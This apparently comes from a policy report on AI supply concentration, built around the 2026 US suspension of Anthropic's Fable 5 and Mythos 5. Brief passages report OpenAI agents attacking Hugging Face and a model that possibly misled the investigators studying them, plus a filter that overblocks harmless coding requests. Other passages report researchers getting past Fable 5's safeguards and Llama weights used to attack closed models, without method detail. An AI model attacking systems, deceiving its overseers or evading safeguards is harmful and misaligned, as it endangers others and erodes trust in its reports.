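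Burnat and Davidson argue that lock-in also weakens safety. In their model, customers who cannot easily leave a supplier gain less from monitoring it, so they monitor less, and the supplier spends less on preventing harm. In their worked example, which uses invented numbers, cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 on their scale lowers the chance of harm from 37% to 27%, and adding independent audits lowers it to zero. Nobody seems to have measured switching costs between frontier models directly.

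These switching costs may be lower than those assumed in the model. Many customers reach AI models through similar interfaces, and cloud stores that sell several developers' models make it easier to try another. The number of customers who already pay for two models may matter more than the average switching cost, because those customers will have done most of the work of switching before anything goes wrong.

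## When a frontier model was withdrawn

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to its two newest models within hours. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend software against hackers.

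| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on testing frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers |
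| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### The order and Anthropic's objections

The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

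In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane puts the deadline at about 90 minutes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59pm, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. The error message recommended Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. A report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, prompted the order. The researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities.

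Anthropic replied that several weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities in its own tests. It called the weakness narrow and said that recalling products for such weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

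Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic or people close to it, and a government worried about hacking has good reason to keep details secret. But officials don't seem to have explained why Fable 5 was more dangerous than models already on sale. The order also went well beyond the stated fear. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence had a factual basis but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

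The legal basis was also questionable. For years the department had told companies that using cloud software remotely did not count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees the model's answers but not its weights. The government's best reply is probably that rivals can train their own models on large numbers of those answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

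### What Anthropic agreed to

The first relief came on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. He lifted the remaining controls four days later. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments that Anthropic made in return:

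1. It would look for security risks and deal with them.
2. It would work with the government on protocols for its current and future models.
3. It would report malicious activity.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and customers got no protection against another sudden withdrawal. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

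Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a newly trained filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and these then went to Opus 4.8. Until 7 July, subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to buy credits to use it.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to new models, assign technical staff to help them, set up research teams for shared priorities and provide significant computing power. Nearly all of this is a fixed cost, which Anthropic can easily afford. A much smaller developer might struggle to match it, or to send engineers to meet officials almost every day, as Anthropic did in June. If informal reviews become routine, they could favour large developers more than the current statutes do. No small developer seems to have gone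 through one yet.

### The executive order and GPT-5.6

The June letter relied on export-control law, not on the executive order that Trump had signed ten days earlier. That order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up a voluntary system. Officials develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

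The order adds that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official described this as a bar on any mandatory federal licensing. The wording is narrower, because it denies officials a new licensing power but does not remove the powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

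OpenAI faced a milder restriction. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. About 20 organisations got access at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company agreed because it thought this was the best route to a broad release, but that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

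The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and the public launch came 13 days after the preview began. The White House denied giving permission and said none was required. The delay did not interrupt customers' service, since they kept the OpenAI models they already had. In the earlier invented example, where a month's wait cost an established developer $75 million, a 13-day wait would cost it about $32 million.

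The two episodes overlapped, though. From 26 June to 1 July, decisions by the same government kept the public from using the newest model from either Anthropic or OpenAI. Paying both companies as insurance would not have given a customer access to either model. Older models were good enough to keep the damage small, but the overlap shows how one regulator can interrupt supply from otherwise independent companies at the same time.

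Officials finished the testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. A developer outside the talks therefore cannot easily tell whether its next model will be covered.

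### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The label restricts the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

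The label rested on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one.

This was an interruption only in a narrow sense, because the Pentagon itself chose to stop and civilian customers kept their access. The cause was the Pentagon's objection to limits that the developer had set on its own product, not a safety rule. Still, it shows that a customer can lose a supplier through a dispute over terms, which matters more when only three companies sell the strongest models.

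### What users did without Fable 5

The best data come from programmers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment. Programmers propose changes on the code-sharing site GitHub as pull requests, and Anthropic's coding tool can record which model helped with each one. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

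| Period | Pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| First three days on sale | 82.3% |
| Suspension | 0.9% |
| Two weeks after its return | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of these requests named Opus 4.8, so most of the work moved to an older model from the same company. But the percentages count only requests that credit a Claude model, so they exclude any work that moved to a rival's tool. The first figure is also high partly because Hua selected people who had just tried Fable 5.

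The developers' output did not fall. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day each before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, counting work done with any tool. The share of their work that projects accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, but the 95% range, from −1.4 to +4.3, includes zero.

This is good evidence that these people switched easily, but weaker evidence about the quality of their work. More than 90% of requests were accepted anyway, which left little room for a better model to help, and the authors themselves accepted 95% of the requests in a sample. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days. A company that had spent a year building software around it would have had much more to redo. The data do not cover the organisations that used Mythos 5 for defence, for whom an older model may have been a much poorer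 substitute.

Some traffic did go to rivals. *Quantitative Analysis*, a 2026 study, used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. Anthropic's share of the text that customers sent fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last full week of the suspension. The share of Z.ai's open-weight GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%.

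The zero is misleading, because the weekly figures seem to leave out an older GLM model that already had between 1.5% and 2% of the traffic. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, and a good cheap model would have won customers even without the suspension. Anthropic's volume in that last week was about 5% below the release week but still roughly a fifth above the week before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic seems to have lost some of the boost from a new product but kept its existing business.

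*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a press article reposted on the Link mailing list, reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's revenue. Growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. The article also reports that businesses soon spent more on Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model released in late July, than on Fable 5. Willison quotes billing data in which Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of business spending on Anthropic's models in July, after Fable 5 had returned. Price may therefore explain the weak return to Fable 5 at least as well as lost trust does.

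Nobody seems to have measured customers' losses from the suspension. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, report that businesses which had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, usually with no claim under their contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski are mainly concerned about countries that have no frontier developer. They suggest open-weight models as one hedge, but warn that China could restrict its companies' future releases too.

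### How this differed from a plant closure

When the model was suspended, customers lost a product at short notice over a safety concern, as they do when a drug plant closes. But the plants in Ohio, Michigan and Ahmedabad shut because of poor quality, whereas officials used their discretion to suspend one model over a defect whose importance experts disputed. Compliance costs had not driven out any rival beforehand, and no developer left the market afterwards, so the case is not evidence that safety rules reduce the number of suppliers.

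The withdrawal is also only a mild test of whether having few suppliers makes supply fragile. A plant closure usually stops many drugs at once, but Anthropic kept selling its other models and could presumably serve them on the same computers. It also had a new filter within about two weeks, while Baxter needed almost five months to return its flooded plant to normal output. An order against all of a leading developer's models would have been a far harder test, because its rivals would have needed a lot of extra computing capacity at once.

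The FDA gives drug makers 15 business days to reply to its inspectors and often relaxes its rules for plants that patients depend on. Lutnick gave Anthropic a few hours, and the first trusted organisations waited two weeks for an exemption. One reading is that frontier developers are not yet too important to fail, which helps enforcement but leaves customers more exposed to withdrawals.

### Who should be able to stop a release

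The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the current system disguised licensing and considers it worse in some ways than open licensing. Anthropic had no formal appeal and got its models back through private negotiation. The government published no reasons, so nobody outside the talks knows what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Cato also fears that a president could use such powers to punish companies he dislikes. It considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but thinks regulators under such a process at least have to give technical reasons and answer to Congress.

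The fear of punishment is reasonable, given the August ruling on the Pentagon's label. Bove also cites Politico's reporting that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. But OpenAI faced a similar demand in the same month, so officials were probably worried about hacking as well.

There is also a good case for some power of this kind. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts. If criminals gained that ability through a product on general sale, a hearing that took months would come too late, and publishing the evidence first might help them. The developer would lose money every day the model was off, so it is a poor judge of whether the withdrawal is justified. For an open-weight model, the power would have to apply before release, because nobody can recall the copies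 afterwards.

Anthropic accepts much of this. In its statement on the day of the order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later asked for the same rules to apply to every frontier developer. Anthropic disagreed with the government about evidence and procedure. Cato also wants Congress to write the rules, but it is much more wary than Anthropic of giving officials a veto.

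A legal process would not necessarily bring a model back sooner. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have allowed a 45-day suspension on a preliminary finding, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline. With a legal process, though, developers and customers would know in advance what could trigger a suspension and how long it could last.

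## Proposals to keep AI rules from narrowing supply

Some proposals would make AI rules cheaper for small developers to follow, while others would help customers cope when a model becomes unavailable. Each has a rough counterpart in drug policy.

| Proposal for AI | Closest drug policy | What the drug record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter duties for smaller developers | Generic drug fees that rise with company size | Some support, but each threshold brings a jump in cost |
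| Rules that wait until AI can do the compliance work | Cheaper proof, such as bioequivalence tests | Supports cheaper proof, not delay |
| Shared or public testing | American and European regulators using each other's inspections | Saves duplicate work; effect on supplier numbers unknown |
| Competing private regulators | Outside reviewers for plants the FDA distrusts | Very little evidence |
| Public computing | Subsidies for domestic plants | Poor results, but only in a simulation |
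| Buying from several developers | Tenders with several winners | No results yet |
| Easier switching | Interchangeable generics | Easy switching, but very thin margins |
| Open weights as a reserve | Compulsory stocks | Stocks buy time |
| Notice periods and fallback models | FDA leniency during a shortage | Kept drugs available but weakened enforcement |

### Lighter duties for smaller developers

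Legislators already use thresholds to spare small developers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that passed a compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Law and AI. The cost condition would have kept the law from reaching smaller firms as chip prices fell. Newer proposals base the threshold on a company's total AI spending instead, because training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do.

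Any threshold gives firms a reason to stay just below it, which is a weakness of both the redesigned generic drug fees and the European compute threshold.

A charge that rises smoothly would remove the jump. Suppose developers paid 0.5% of whatever they spent on AI development above $100 million a year. A firm spending $333 million would pay about $1.2 million, and one spending $3.3 billion would pay $16 million. Neither would gain much by spending slightly less. Regulators would also have to count affiliates together, as the FDA does, or a large developer could split itself up to pay less.

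A developer's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, though. A small company whose model can help build a weapon needs the same tests as a large one. American drug law sets lower fees for small generic drug companies but holds their plants to the same quality rules. An equivalent AI rule would reduce paperwork and fees for small developers but require the same tests for dangerous abilities, leaving open who pays for them.

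### Rules that wait for cheap compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once software can handle most of the work of complying with it. They expect AI systems to do much of that work soon. Some developers already use models to attack other models in search of weaknesses, and AI could also run safety tests, draft reports and answer regulators' questions.

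One example is a proposed law against exporting the weights of models that make it much easier for a novice to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary found that an automated test could identify such models. The test's false positive and false negative rates could each be at most 1%. It would also have to cost at most $10,000 per model and be available to every firm on fair terms. The law would cover only models trained with at least $10 million of compute, so the test would cost at most 0.1% of what the developer spent on that compute.

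The accuracy condition may be impossible to check. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous without a miss. Nobody has 300 such models, and making them would be dangerous. The Secretary would have to accept weaker proof, or the law would never take effect. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger could bring a rule into force too late, and that someone could use the test to train a model to be dangerous.

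Automation also does little to reduce waiting and refusals, which made up most of the cost in the earlier example of an approval regime. Triggers would therefore help most with laws that mainly require reports, which already cost the leading developers little.

Bioequivalence testing made generics cheaper to approve, but their makers still needed some proof before selling them. Another proposal in the same paper is closer to bioequivalence testing. Firms that properly use an approved compliance tool would be presumed to comply unless a regulator showed otherwise, which would lower the cost of compliance without delaying the rule.

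### Shared testing

Good safety tests cost much more to design than to reuse, so developers could save money by sharing them. If a set of biology tests costs $5 million to develop, ten developers sharing it would pay $500,000 each instead of $5 million. A government could also pay for the tests, perhaps from the charge described above. American and European drug regulators similarly save effort by using each other's inspection reports.

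The main risk of a shared test is that a flaw in it would make every developer miss the same danger. Developers might also train their models to pass the test. Using two or three independently designed tests would cost more but reduce both risks.

California has taken a small step towards avoiding duplicate work. SB 813, signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to set up a system for designating independent verification organisations by 2028. The agency should, where practicable, accept audits that developers have already done to meet similar requirements, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, but Illinois passed a law in July that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports.

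Outside investigations can also depend on the developer's money. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI provided the credits free and that METR relied on an OpenAI model from the same family as the agents. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI can afford $400,000, but for a small developer it would add about 3% to the cost of a $14 million training run. Public funding for these investigations would help small developers and make the results easier to trust.

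Testing before release does not guarantee that a model stays available. Anthropic says government testers in the United States and Britain, along with private organisations, spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The Commerce Department restricted the model three days after release. New evidence can justify such a restriction, but developers benefit more from shared tests if agencies have to explain why they depart from the results.

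### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to hire one licensed regulator but could switch to another. Regulators would compete on cost and convenience but not on strictness, because a regulator that failed to deliver the required results would lose its licence.

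Suppose a government wanted to stop people from using frontier models to make biological weapons. It would set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would judge whether each testing company's methods gave high confidence that a model did not help attackers, and raise its requirements as the methods improved. Small developers would not need to build their own testing teams.

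Hadfield and Clark recognise that a market must be big enough to support several regulators, and frontier AI may be too small. Suppose ten developers each spend $3 million a year on regulators' services, and a competent testing team costs $8 million a year. The market could support three regulators at most, and price competition might leave fewer. As with a low-volume drug, sales would be too small to cover the fixed costs of many suppliers.

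Hadfield and Clark raise the possibility of limiting each regulator's share of the market. But if three regulators each had a third of the market and the limit were 40%, the other two could together take on only 40% of a failed regulator's clients. The government would have to suspend the limit just when it was most needed, or the rest of those clients might have no one to certify their models.

Another worry is that developers will choose lenient regulators. Accident counts can reveal a lenient regulator of self-driving cars, but there are no counts for a catastrophe that has never happened, so spotting leniency there depends heavily on the expert panel. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market in which developers choose their regulators, and warns against rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. It recommends paying them by default and withholding the money when they miss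 something they should have found.

Many of the people able to do this work are now employed by AI developers and may own shares in them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making them sell those shares, or capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the proposal would cover.

The closest drug example is the independent review that let Intas ship cisplatin from a plant the FDA did not trust. It shows that an outside reviewer can keep a product available, but it does not show that competition between reviewers works.

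### Public computing

Governments can lower developers' largest fixed cost by giving them computing power. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing's city government spends 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year on computing subsidies for companies working with large AI models. By the earlier estimates, that would pay for one training run at the European threshold or a tenth of one at the American threshold. A subsidy of this size can help universities and firms that adapt existing models, but it cannot create another frontier developer.

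Even subsidies for firms that adapt models do not always help consumers. Qian and colleagues analyze a market in which one large developer sells its model to two competing firms that adapt it. In this market, subsidies benefit consumers only if computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. When they are expensive, promoting price competition between the two firms works better.

Public computers may be more useful as spare capacity. If a major developer stopped serving customers, a public cluster could run an open-weight model for hospitals and emergency services while private companies expanded. The poor results of the simulated subsidy for American drug plants are little evidence about this use, since they were caused by higher production costs in the United States.

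### Second sources and easier switching

Customers can protect themselves by paying for models from two developers. Suppose a company spends $150,000 preparing its software to work with a second model and $30,000 a year keeping it ready, an average of $80,000 a year over three years. With a one-in-ten chance each year of losing its main model for a few weeks, the second model is worth the money only if an interruption would cost the company more than $800,000. Many companies can reasonably accept that risk, especially if an older model from the same developer would be good enough.

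If a hospital or power grid lost its AI supplier, other people would bear much of the harm, so its operator has less reason than an ordinary business to arrange a backup. Hospitals have a similar reason to underinvest in reliable drugs. Governments could therefore require critical services to have a tested second supplier without requiring one of every business.

The choice of the second developer matters because one government can restrict both at the same time, as the American government did in June 2026 with new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reports that European and Canadian leaders worried that Washington could cut off their projects. In the French article *Les experts dénoncent les motivations obscures de la suspension*, experts advise using a gateway, software that can send requests to several providers,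 built on open models that customers run themselves.

Regulators could make it easier to switch AI providers by requiring common interfaces and letting customers take their data with them. Korinek and Vipra point to European payment rules that help new payment companies compete with banks. A similar rule for AI might cover saved conversations and the examples a company used to adapt a model. A customer would still have to test whether its instructions worked on the new model.

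When customers can switch suppliers very easily, makers compete so hard on price that they have little money left for reliable plants, as has happened with generic drugs. AI is far from that point, but customers who can switch easily also need good information about reliability, or developers will compete mainly on price and test scores.

### Open weights as a reserve

An open-weight model can serve as a reserve that anyone can copy. Unlike Finland's compulsory drug stocks, it never runs out. Korinek and Vipra add that because copying a finished model costs almost nothing, giving it away benefits consumers most.

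The safety objection to open-weight models is that their developers cannot recall them or make people install a safer version, and users can retrain them to remove their safeguards. By contrast, Pfizer could recall penicillin that contained particles, and Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 for every user at once. Open weights can also make closed models less safe. Researchers used the weights of Meta's Llama to develop attacks that worked against ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

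One reply is that a reserve does not need to be the newest model. Most programmers who lost Fable 5 seem to have managed well with an older one. Developers could delay releasing weights until software companies have had time to fix the weaknesses that the model could find. O'Keefe and Frazier mention a proposal for a six-month delay. A delay works well against hacking, because companies can repair software, but much less well against biological weapons, because nobody can fix the human body's weaknesses in the same way.

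Another reply is that a ban in one country achieves little while other countries release similar models. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind on hacking skills, they will match the June version of Fable 5 in those skills around the turn of the year. This weakens the case for a purely American ban but does not address concerns about the ability itself.

A sealed reserve might give customers much of the benefit with less of the risk. A developer could deposit its weights with a few approved cloud companies, which would run the model only if the developer failed. The companies could keep the safeguards in place and withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. The reserve would keep the model available if the developer went bankrupt or its data centres failed, but not if the government considered the model itself unsafe. Each extra copy would also give thieves another target.

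### Continuity terms for enforcement

Regulators can also reduce the harm to customers when they withdraw a model. The FDA gives drug makers time to reply to its inspectors and sometimes relaxes its rules in a shortage, whereas the June letter gave Anthropic a few hours and, according to the company, no specific details of the security concern. With a written explanation, a developer would at least know what to fix.

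A notice period suits dangers that grow slowly. If criminals can use a model to break into computers, two weeks' notice gives them two more weeks to do it, so a fallback model is better protection. The law could require developers to keep the previous version ready to serve customers for, say, six months after releasing a new one. A newcomer with no previous version could name an open-weight model as its fallback or arrange for a rival to serve its customers.

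Officials could also approve some users in advance. If the government had already checked the organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend software, it could have exempted them on the first day, provided the danger came from other users and not from the model's own behaviour.

The too-important-to-fail problem is a reason to limit these protections. A fallback model worsens the problem less than leniency does, because the developer still loses sales of its newest product. Any permission to keep selling the suspended model should have an end date and an independent check, as the permission for Intas's cisplatin did.

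### Three reasons to do something else

Some people think lawmakers should hold off on AI rules because early rules could entrench the current leaders and push the technology down a particular path before anyone knows which risks are real. This argument has some force against licensing but much less against reporting duties, which cost the leaders little and came after the market had already become concentrated. Governments can also intervene without AI rules. Officials suspended Fable 5 using an export-control law because no AI statute gave them a suitable power. A modest law with clear procedures might have been less disruptive.

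Others argue that a few well-supervised developers are safer than many. Models of development races give this some support, and a regulator can watch five companies more closely than fifty. But Korinek and Vipra warn that while competition can tempt developers to cut corners, a dominant company can gather resources faster, build more powerful models and have less reason to take precautions. They think a responsible monopolist might develop AI more carefully, but nobody can guarantee that the monopolist will be responsible.

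Customers need several companies that can supply a good enough model at short notice, but they don't need many competing at the frontier. Delayed public release of model weights, spare computing capacity and tested fallbacks could meet this need without adding another company to the race, so they are easier to defend on safety grounds than subsidies for new frontier developers.

Korinek and Vipra favour competition law as the main tool against concentration. They accept that demanding safety rules might reduce competition, but want antitrust authorities to offset this so that regulators don't have to weaken the rules. Authorities could block mergers, challenge exclusive deals between AI developers and cloud companies, and stop a dominant developer from favouring its own products. This approach addresses chips, clouds and distribution, which probably do more than current safety rules to limit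 the number of leading developers.

Competition law has limits. Korinek and Vipra warn that action after the fact often comes too late in digital markets, and report that large technology companies have been investing in AI start-ups instead of buying them. A rival can also disappear without an ordinary takeover, as Inflection did. Blocking mergers does not bring in a new supplier when a market is too small to cover another firm's fixed costs, as many generic drug markets are.
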